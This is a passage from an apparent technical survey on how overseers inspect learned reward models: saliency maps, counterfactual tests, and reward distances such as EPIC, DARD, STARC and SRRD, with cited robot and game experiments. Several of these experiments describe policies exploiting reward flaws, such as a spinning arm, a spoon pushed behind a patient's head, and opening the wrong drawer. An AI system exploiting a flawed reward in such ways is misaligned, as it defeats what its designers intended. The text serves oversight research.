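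In Breakout, the reward model's output depended most on the position of the ball, which makes sense because the ball scores points by hitting bricks. In Seaquest, it depended most on the score display. This is because Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same frame that earns the reward, so a network can predict the reward from any change in those pixels without recognising the digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work.

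Michaud and colleagues then removed the display from both games. The Breakout network's outputs stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier, as expected from the maps. They then trained policies in both versions of each game, using either the true reward or the output of the original reward network. The table gives the true return of each policy.

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
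|---|---|---|
| Breakout with score | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout without score | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest with score | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest without score | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Removing the score display made learning harder even with the true reward, so the fair comparison is between the learned and true rewards in the same row of the table. In Seaquest, the learned reward produced 41% of the true reward's return with the score visible and 58% without it. In Breakout, the share fell from 39% to 35%. The table has no error bars, so the increase in Seaquest may be chance, but neither game shows the collapse one might expect from the map when the network loses its most important input.

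### When a salient feature matters

The study's main negative result concerned saliency maps, which show what changes the reward but not whether the change affects behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by 1,000 has no effect on behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly, but it can send the agent to a different state. Standard attribution methods treat every change in output alike, so they raise many false alarms. They can also miss faults, and Michaud and colleagues warned engineers against a false sense of security.

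Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found cases where a wrong feature did ruin the policy. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They labelled the comparisons using a known true reward, so the labels contained no human error.

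| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for the bad policies than for the good ones, so a failure of the reinforcement learning algorithm could not explain the bad policies. In the reaching task, the bad policy got a learned reward of 45.0 and the good policy got 3.4.

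Gradient maps helped to explain the failures. In one failure, the reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. The learned reward rose slightly with joint speed, because fast movement and high reward were weakly correlated in the training data. The spinning arm moved much faster than the arm in the training data, and this small slope multiplied by a very large speed gave a large reward. Because a small slope looks unimportant on a gradient map, Tien and colleagues also plotted the range of each feature along the policy's path next to its gradient.

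In the feeding task, the error involved a feature that does matter. Let d be the distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward is highest when |d| is 0, whereas the learned reward keeps rising as d falls. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the face, where almost all the training examples were. Once the spoon reaches the mouth, the learned reward encourages the robot to keep moving it, behind the patient's head.

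A feature's brightness on the map is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do. The harm depends on whether a policy can change the feature, by how much, and whether doing so yields more reward than the intended behaviour. In the grid with two goals, the easiest way to hide a goal block was still to stand on it.

### Removing shaping before plotting

Some false alarms come from potential shaping, which can change every number in a reward function without changing the best policy. Jenner and Gleave proposed a method for removing as much of this shaping as possible before inspecting the reward. It searches for the potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible, then plots that reward instead of the original. The method uses only the reward model's outputs, so it works with any kind of reward model.

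One measure of simplicity is the average size of the reward, ignoring its sign, which is low when most moves earn nothing. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which is low when the reward varies smoothly. In the grid example from the first section, shaping by distance gave four moves the rewards 1.1, −0.7, 2 and −0.8, with an average size of 1.15. Adding a potential equal to the number of steps to the goal turns them back into 0, 0, 1 and 0, with an average size of 0.25. The search isn't given this potential, but it can get close to it by gradually lowering the average.

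Jenner and Gleave tried the method on a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, which they disguised with several kinds of shaping, including random numbers. In each case the method recovered a picture close to the original. It also worked on a reward for following a particular diagonal path.

The method helped less with rewards learned by a network. In the grid, a reward model trained on simulated preferences stayed noisy after simplification, although the goal square became somewhat easier to see. A reward learned from demonstrations was even further from the true reward. But in mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, simplification made the reward curves much easier to read, especially when the simulated preferences favored partial progress, as real people's preferences tend to.

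The noise that remains in a learned reward is probably error, since the method could remove shaping from clean rewards. This makes the method a useful first step before drawing a saliency map, but it would not have exposed the fault in Michaud and colleagues' grid network. That network's outputs on ordinary moves were already as simple as the true reward, so a cleaner plot of those moves would still have looked right. The mountain car plots have a similar limit because they show only the states that an expert driver visits.

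### Comparing two trajectories

Another way to address the problem is to compare courses of action instead of single inputs. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) take a short stretch of an agent's path and construct an alternative from the same starting state. The user sees both, with the average reward of each. If a car's average reward is 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user may suspect that the reward penalises swerving.

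Almost any path has many alternatives, so the method scores each pair on six criteria. The two paths should differ greatly in reward but otherwise be similar. They should be short and start at a moment when the choice of action matters. The alternative should be something a trained agent could plausibly do, and each new pair should differ from those the user has already seen. Wehner and colleagues compared two ways of finding such pairs. One is a tree search that tries many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. The other departs from the original path for three steps and then follows the policy again.

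The test environment was a grid representing a burning building, where an agent earns 10 for each person it rescues and 1 for each step it uses a fire extinguisher. The method generated explanations of a reward learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations. A small neural network stood in for the user in the evaluation, so how much a person would learn from the explanations remains unknown. The network was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-picked features, and then predicted the rewards of new paths. Training on pairs from the tree search gave the best predictions, but the correlation between predicted and actual rewards never exceeded 0.60.

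Both paths in a pair consist of moves the agent could really make, which keeps users from drawing conclusions from impossible images. This restriction also limits what users can discover. In Michaud and colleagues' original grid, no sequence of moves produces two goal blocks or none, so no pair of paths could have distinguished the true rule from the shortcut.

Shaping can also distort the comparison. When γ is close to 1, the shaping terms along a path add up to roughly the potential of its last state minus that of its first. The two paths share their first state but may end in different states, so shaping can account for part of the difference in their rewards. An overseer can avoid most of this distortion by comparing paths of equal length that end in the same state.

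### Changing the scene or the instruction

With modern robot reward models, an overseer can also keep the robot's movements fixed and change something else. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) does this at the labelling stage. If a person pulls a robot arm away from a laptop that has a cup beside it, the arm also moves away from the cup, and the network can't learn from this correction which object mattered. The person can instead replay the arm's original movement and move the laptop, so that only the laptop's position changes.

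In a test with exactly this layout, none of the models learned from arm corrections that the laptop was what mattered. After edits to the scene, one model, which received the arm's position relative to each object, came close to the intended reward. Two models that had to work out such relations themselves marked too wide an area as forbidden. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the experiment shows that the edits contain the missing information, but it doesn't show that ordinary users would provide it.

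Another way to test a reward model is to reword the instruction and keep the recording the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) paired 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 rewordings of their instructions, after filtering out those that changed the meaning. In one example, a reward model gave the same recording 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

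The researchers counted how often a recording got a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another. When the rewording described the end state instead of the action, or the reverse, this happened for 61% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% with GPT-5.1, both general models from 2025. For two smaller models trained specifically to score robots, the figures were 9% and 11%. When the researchers used the models to choose the best of several recorded attempts, the less consistent models chose worse attempts than more consistent models with a similar average error.

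The advantage of specialised models may not hold everywhere. In FailBench, which draws on 14 public sources, models trained to detect robot failures did consistently worse than nearly all the general ones. Jeung and colleagues built their test from a collection by the makers of the two specialised models, and that choice may have favoured them.

### Checking whether the flaw will grow

Best-of-several selection is only a mild form of optimisation. An overseer could train a policy to find out whether a flaw will shape it during training, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, developed a less demanding check for a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used Robometer, the reward model that learned partly from automatically generated comparisons.

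Robometer performed well on the usual measure, scoring a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one 85% of the time. But in most of the failures, the robot achieved very little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, close to chance. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one, so it recognised the action but not which drawer the instruction meant.

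The check uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by exp(r/β) and then rescales. When β is large, training is gentle and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new probability of an outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, is then approximately

p_new(c) ≈ p_old(c) · [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all attempts)/β].

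An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if it scores lower than success. Before training, attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32, so the formula predicts that both outcomes will become more common and the feeble failures less common.

Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have thought Robometer was working well.

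Comparing a bad outcome's score with the scores of all attempts is right only if the bad outcome can replace any of them. In a stacking task, the robot chose between a target cube and a decoy mainly by position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of those two kinds of stack. In one arrangement, decoy stacks scored higher (0.67 against 0.55), and training raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts. In two other arrangements, the comparison predicted that decoy stacks would not become more common, and they disappeared.

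A counterfactual test also led to a repair of the reward. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position in the simulator, rendered the images again and rescored them with Robometer. The average score for wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Policies trained on these scores opened the wrong drawer about as often as those trained on the simulator's record. In real-robot tests with 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.8% after training on the repaired reward.

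The check gave the right answer in all nine of the team's training studies, including seven where the team made the prediction beforehand. It needed between 120 and 512 attempts by the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 for a training run. However, the studies covered only two tasks. A more basic limitation is that someone must already suspect that opening the wrong drawer is a failure worth counting.

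### The order of an inspection

Maps and counterfactual inputs can raise that suspicion. Suppose an overseer has a reward model for stacking the green block on the red one, and nobody has trained a policy on it yet.

1. Map. Remove shaping if possible, then blur one region of the image at a time, in successful and failed attempts and from every camera. Suppose the output depends heavily on the front camera's view of the two blocks and hardly at all on the side views.

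2. Hypothesis. State a rule that could explain the map and that differs from the intended one somewhere. Here it might be that the network gives a high score whenever green appears directly above red in the front view. "The network looks at the blocks" would be too vague, because the intended rule also depends on the blocks.

3. Counterfactual test. Hold the green block in front of the red one, so that it appears to be on top from the front but not from the side. The intended reward is low and the suspected rule gives a high one. As a control, make a change that should not matter, such as moving a blue block in the background. If the score also jumps then, the network may just be reacting badly to unfamiliar images.

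4. Check against behaviour. Record a few hundred attempts by the policy that training will start from, mark those in which the block only appears to be stacked, and compare their average score with that of the attempts they could replace. A higher average predicts that training will make the trick more common, so the reward needs new labels or a repair first. If no attempt shows the trick, there is no average to compare, and the overseer has to stage some examples or train a trial policy. A lower average is reassuring only for the starting policy, because longer training can produce behaviour that was not in the sample.

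## Measuring how far a learned reward is from the intended one

Inspecting the stacking reward tests one suspected flaw at a time. In simulators and benchmarks, the intended reward is usually available as a program, so an overseer can instead compare the whole learned reward with it. This comparison helps the overseer choose a reward-learning method before anyone uses it on a task whose reward nobody can write down.

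The average gap between two rewards can be a misleading measure of how different they are. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant creates a large gap without changing how the reward ranks policies. A very small reward and its negative have a small gap, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Potential shaping can also create a large gap without changing the ranking.

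In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that ignores both shaping and scale. EPIC first rewrites each reward function in a standard form, a step called canonicalisation, so that rewards differing only by shaping come out the same. It then correlates the two standard forms over a coverage distribution, which is a chosen set of transitions with their frequencies.

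### Canonicalising a reward

The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lower-case letters stand for one particular transition. S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all independent. E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving s, over all actions and next states, and E[R(S, A, S′)] is the average over all transitions.

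To see why shaping disappears, put the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) through the formula on its own, and write m for the average potential. The four parts become:

- the reward itself: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ times the average for leaving s′: γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- minus the average for leaving s: −γm + Φ(s)
- minus γ times the overall average: −γ²m + γm

The terms sum to 0. The canonical form of a sum of rewards is the sum of their canonical forms, so adding shaping to any reward leaves its canonical form unchanged.

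Suppose an agent can move between any of three states, A, B and C, or stay where it is. The true reward is 2 for arriving at A, 1 for B and 0 for C, wherever the agent came from. Now add shaping with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a potential that is 3 at C and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | True reward | After shaping | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
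| A to C | 0 | 2.7 | −1 |
| C to A | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| C to B | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| C to C | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |

For the move from A to C, the shaped reward is 2.7. The average shaped reward is −1.1 for leaving C, 1.9 for leaving A and 0.9 overall, so the canonical value is 2.7 + 0.9 × (−1.1) − 1.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −1.

The last column is the true reward minus its average of 1. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* that this holds for any reward that depends only on the next state.

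### The Pearson distance

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so differences in scale don't affect the distance. In the three-state example, canonicalisation reduces the distance between the true and shaped rewards from 0.77 to 0. Without it, their correlation over all nine moves is −0.18, which puts two equivalent rewards further apart than two uncorrelated ones.

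Correlating the total rewards of whole episodes can give a nonzero distance between equivalent rewards. When Gleave and colleagues tried this for an agent moving along a line, two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart. This happens because shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to each total, which varies when episodes start in different places.

A learned reward that gives 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C is actually wrong, because it puts the two lesser states, B and C, in the wrong order.

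| Next states in the coverage | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B only | 1 | 0 |
| B and C only | −1 | 1 |

The same pair of rewards can score as identical, halfway apart or opposite, depending on the coverage. The rollout method would detect no error, because a policy trained on the learned reward always goes to A. But if A becomes unreachable after deployment, that policy will go to C, the worst state.

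Gleave and colleagues built a similar pair on a 3-by-3 grid. One reward favours a particular path, and the other penalises falling off a cliff beside it. The two rewards have the same optimal policy when the agent's moves always succeed, but different ones when it sometimes slips. Their EPIC distance is 0.27.

### What the distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, π* and π̂ their optimal policies, and G a policy's expected true return. Then

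G(π*) − G(π̂) ≤ 16K ‖R‖₂ D(R, R̂) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the true reward. K depends on the coverage. It must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any transition is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given step.

In the three-state example, equal coverage gives each of the nine moves a probability of 1/9. An optimal policy soon stays at A for good, making the same move with probability 1, so K has to be 9. With γ = 0.9 and a distance of 0.5, the bound exceeds 900, but no policy can fall more than 20 short of the best, so the bound is useless as an estimate of regret. The theorem is still valuable because it shows that regret must shrink to 0 as the distance does, under any rules of movement, including those of an environment nobody has tested.

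The coverage condition explains the distance of 0 in the second row of the table. While the agent can reach A, both optimal policies go there, the coverage includes their moves, and the regret is 0. Once the agent can't reach A, the learned reward leads it to C. That move has zero coverage, so no value of K is large enough and the guarantee no longer applies.

A large distance, however, does not guarantee high regret. If an environment sends the agent to a random state regardless of its action, every policy earns the same return, so regret is always 0.

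### A maze and a mirage

Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in PointMaze, a simulation in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward networks with labels or demonstrations based on a known true reward: one directly on reward values, one on preference comparisons, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to 0 are better.

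| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
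| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward went with a good return under every coverage distribution, even after the wall had moved. Smaller differences in distance are a poor guide to return, since the preference reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward but led to a higher return in the changed maze.

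The adversarial rewards show how badly a policy's success can mislead someone judging its reward. The adversarial method trains a policy to imitate an expert while training a reward network to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. The policies trained alongside these networks got returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as policies trained on the true reward. But policies trained from scratch on the finished networks got −27.3 and −30.7. An overseer who had only watched the original policies would have approved both rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves those policies made but wrong for the moves a new policy tries while learning.

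The team designed the Mirage reward as a case where the distance would fail. It matches the true reward except near one spot, far from the agent and on the opposite side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely gets that far and an expert has no reason to go there, so the distance is tiny under either coverage. The mixed coverage combines expert moves, which take the agent around the wall, with random moves, which make it stray from the route. The agent therefore reaches that spot, and the distance rises to 0.40.

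### Low error and high regret

Ordinary test accuracy has the same weakness. A reward model can have low average error on its data even though a policy trained on that model has high regret. Fluri and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

Suppose a learned reward is exactly right about A and B but gives 3 for C instead of 0, and C appears in only one of every 1,000 test transitions. The average error is 0.003, but the best policy under this reward goes to C and stays there, earning the lowest true return possible. EPIC doesn't help if it uses the same transitions, because the distance is only 0.09, about the same as for the usable preference reward in the maze under expert coverage. The distance rises to 0.87 when the three states are covered equally.

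Fluri and colleagues proved that, for a fixed data distribution that covers every transition, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. If C made up a third of the test data, an average error of 0.003 would mean that C's learned reward was off by at most 0.009, too little to make C look better than A. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as in language model training, does not generally prevent this.

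*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) examined methods that revise a reward function over several rounds, and used EPIC to measure how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own. The distance had almost no relation to the benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on a set of robot manipulation tasks and +0.08 on simulated control tasks. Narrow coverage may also explain this result, since all the transitions came from competent policies and a flaw that only a less competent policy would encounter could go unnoticed. The missing lower bound is another possible reason, because a reward can be far from the benchmark's and still train a good policy.

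### Rewards for impossible moves

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, canonicalisation needs rewards for moves that no agent could make. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a network trained on real behaviour gives unreliable scores to moves like these, for example a home robot teleporting across a room. These unreliable scores may partly explain why the adversarial rewards in the maze were far from the true reward even under expert coverage.

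Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of how the environment works to choose more realistic moves:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state the agent can reach from s with a random action, and S″ is one it can reach from s′. The last term still includes some impossible moves, since S″ need not be reachable from S′, but both states are close to the original transition. The term has to pair these two states to cancel the potentials left over from the other terms. The rest of the calculation is the same as EPIC's.

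Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves to a target. The table gives each reward's distances from the true reward and the returns of policies trained on it.

| Reward | DARD, random coverage | DARD, expert coverage | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.4 |
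| Shaped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 83.4 |
| Regression, including impossible moves | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

Under EPIC, the preference reward is slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward is, although the policy trained on the preference reward earned a return of only 33, compared with 82 for the regression reward. DARD ranks the two rewards correctly under both coverages, but under random coverage the gap is only about 0.01, which is too small to indicate such a large difference in return.

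The two regression rewards support the impossible-moves explanation. When the training data included such moves, the EPIC distance under random coverage fell from 0.18 to 0.03. In the team's other environment, where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls, it fell from 0.69 to 0.01. The researchers had deliberately given the second network input features sensitive to teleportation, so that contrast is probably larger than an overseer would usually see.

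In PointMaze, DARD's developers found a weakness that appears when time steps are short and the reward varies smoothly. All the moves available from a state then earn nearly the same reward, so subtracting the average of nearby rewards leaves mostly noise from the network. DARD also assumes that the environment will work the same way after deployment. EPIC doesn't, and the rewards it evaluates for impossible moves become useful if those moves later become possible.

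### Bounds in both directions

Another objection, from Skalse and colleagues, is that EPIC's bound compares regret with the size of the rewards, but an overseer wants to know how much of the achievable return a policy loses. The two measures can differ greatly when large rewards depend on chance.

In a simple example, an agent chooses left or right at every step, and a fair coin then adds 100 to the reward or subtracts 100 from it, regardless of the choice. The true reward gives an extra 1 for choosing left, and the learned reward gives an extra 1 for choosing right. Because both include the coin, their correlation is 0.99995 and their EPIC distance is only 0.005. But the coin averages out to 0 for every policy, so the agent can influence only the extra 1, which the learned reward always gives for the wrong choice. A policy trained on the learned reward therefore earns the lowest possible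 expected true return.

The distances in the STARC family (Standardised Reward Comparison) deal with this by removing chance along with shaping. One member uses a method called value-adjusted levelling, or VAL:

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the state that follows action a in the actual environment, and V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The result is the advantage of each action under that policy. In the coin game, every left move gets 0.5 and every right move −0.5 under the true reward, and the reverse under the learned one. The method then scales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them, which in this case is the maximum.

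Suppose we switch from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The regret is the true return lost by switching, and the worst-case regret is the largest such loss over all pairs of policies that meet this condition. Skalse and colleagues proved that worst-case regret, as a share of the range between the best and worst returns, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. A distance of 0 means that the learned and true rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound in this sense. DARD lacks the lower bound, since impossible moves can still affect it in some environments, and nobody has proved an upper one.

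An experiment tested whether this matters in practice by comparing 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. VAL's improvement is modest, and other details can matter more. Replacing the norms in EPIC's last two steps with an unsuitable combination reduced its correlation to 0.052.

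The theory assumes an exact calculation, which is possible only in small environments. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distances from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is correct, but someone who saw only the 0.90 could not tell that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

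### Sparse recordings

Sometimes the overseer has only a log of transitions with their rewards and can't query the reward function about any others. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Most of the rewards that EPIC averages over are then missing from the log.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, using eight states and randomly generated shaping. Canonicalisation should have given the same result whatever the shaping, and it did when all transitions were present. The unshaped reward was 1 for every move, but the results had a standard deviation of 2.8 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing.

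Their distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), takes its averages over successors that appear in the log. The first four terms resemble those of EPIC:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)],

where S₁ are the states that follow s′, S₂ those that follow s, S₃ all the starting states in the log and S₄ the states that follow them. These groups have different average potentials, so some shaping is left over. Four more terms cancel it:

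E[γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)],

where S₅ follow S₁ and S₆ follow S₂. Only the last two of these terms call for many pairs of states that the log is likely to lack. If that is the only source of missing data, the upper limit on the leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

In the main practical test, the researchers identified which agent had produced a reward function by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. They used seven settings, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. The gains were often modest. For hand-written rewards in a grid, SRRD's accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 69.3% for EPIC and 70.0% for DARD. The test did not measure how well the methods predict regret, which is harder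 than recognising an agent.

Nyanhongo and colleagues criticise STARC for needing a value function, because learning one can take nearly as much compute as training a policy, which these distances are meant to avoid. The objection is weaker for an overseer who wants to compare many rewards in an environment that takes little compute to simulate.

### When there is no true reward

All these tests relied on a known true reward, and Yu and colleagues recommend distance measures mainly for datasets that include one. Outside benchmarks, the overseer needs a substitute for the true reward.

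Gleave and colleagues suggest using a proxy for the true reward, such as a reward model trained on an especially large set of human judgements. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.10 of the true reward and a new model is within 0.05 of the proxy, the new model is within 0.15 of the true reward. However, nobody can measure the proxy's distance from the true reward without having the true reward.

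Human labels can also stand in for the intended reward. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a sentence, as the reward for a simulated humanoid. For one task, the sentence was "a humanoid robot kneeling". They had people label images as kneeling or not, then computed the EPIC distance between these labels and CLIP's scores. Because both depend only on the image, this equals the Pearson distance. The distance fell steadily from the smallest of four CLIP models to the largest. Only policies trained with the largest model learned to kneel, and all of them did. The distance was therefore useful for ranking the models, but not for determining how small it had to be for training to succeed.

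A person can also rank whole attempts and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops such a measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. In endless episodes, shaping doesn't affect the ranking if the compared attempts start from the same distribution of states, because the −Φ(s₀) it leaves in the return is then the same on average.

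With no reference, an overseer can compare several reward models with one another and look for clusters. Gleave and colleagues argue that a large cluster is more likely to be right, since several methods arrived at a similar answer, and that what an overseer learns from interpreting one member should partly carry over to the others. Agreement is good evidence only if the models make independent mistakes. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the rankings of language reward models and concluded that they appear to inherit biases from the pretrained models they started from. The statistical evidence was weak, but the possibility is enough to make agreement among models built from the same pretrained model unconvincing.

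### Language reward models

Researchers have so far used these distances mostly in games and simulated control. For example, *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used EPIC to score rewards learned for simulated robots. Nyanhongo and colleagues left language models to future work. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) report a STARC score for rewards inferred from language models trained to avoid toxic text. However, their formula measures the squared error that remains after the best rescaling and shift. This is not one of Skalse and colleagues' distances and lacks their guarantees.

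The theory is simpler for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt. The episode ends after the answer, so shaping only adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry training leaves this constant undetermined because it uses only score differences.

The constants can be large. *Poolwise* (2026) examined six reward models on HelpSteer2, a collection of answers rated by people, and estimated that 34% to 64% of the variation in scores was between prompts, compared with about zero for the human ratings. A correlation over all prompts and answers would therefore mix real disagreement with constants that don't affect which answer is best.

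For example, take two prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. The true rewards are 1 and 0 for both prompts. A reward model gives 6 and 5 for the first prompt and 1 and 0 for the second. It scores the good answer higher for both prompts, but the distance computed from the raw scores is 0.63, close to that of an unrelated reward. If we first subtract each prompt's average score, the distance is 0. VAL does the same subtraction in this setting, since the value of a prompt is the average score of the fixed policy's answers to it.

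The correction is wrong for comparing the scores of answers across prompts, for instance to select the best examples from a whole dataset. *Poolwise* found that the differences between prompts were useful for that purpose.

### Choosing a distance and its coverage

The choice of distance depends mainly on where the overseer can trust the reward's outputs and what else is available.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
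|---|---|---|
| The rewards are programs, or the environment may change | EPIC | A small distance says little about moves outside the coverage |
| The reward is a network and the environment will stay the same | DARD | Noise dominates if nearby moves earn similar rewards |
| The environment is small, or simulation is cheap | STARC with VAL | Estimates from samples may be far too high |
| Only a log of transitions is available | SRRD | Tests have not shown that it predicts regret |
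| A language model gives one answer per prompt | Pearson distance after subtracting each prompt's average | Wrong for comparisons across prompts |

Whichever distance the overseer uses, the coverage should include the moves of a good policy, random departures from them, and situations that might arise only after deployment. For the stacking robot, that means successful stacks, fumbled ones, and staged scenes such as a green block held in front of the red one. The coverage should not include every conceivable transition, because impossible moves dilute the ones that matter and the learned reward may be meaningless for them.

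The overseer can calibrate the result by using the same samples to measure the distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of it and to a random reward. For EPIC, these distances should be close to 0 and 0.71, respectively. If the distance to the shaped copy is far from 0, as it was in Reacher with STARC, only the order of the distances is usable.

Repeating the calculation with expert, random and mixed coverage also helps. If the distance jumps, as it did for Mirage, the overseer should find the transitions that contributed most to the increase, plot both rewards for them, and test those cases by hand.

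## Finding out what a language reward model prefers

An overseer can use a distance to measure how far a reward model is from a reference, but has to examine the model directly to find out what it rewards. Some methods for doing this need only the model's scores, while others need its weights and internal activity.

### How an answer becomes a score

A language reward model reads a prompt and an answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

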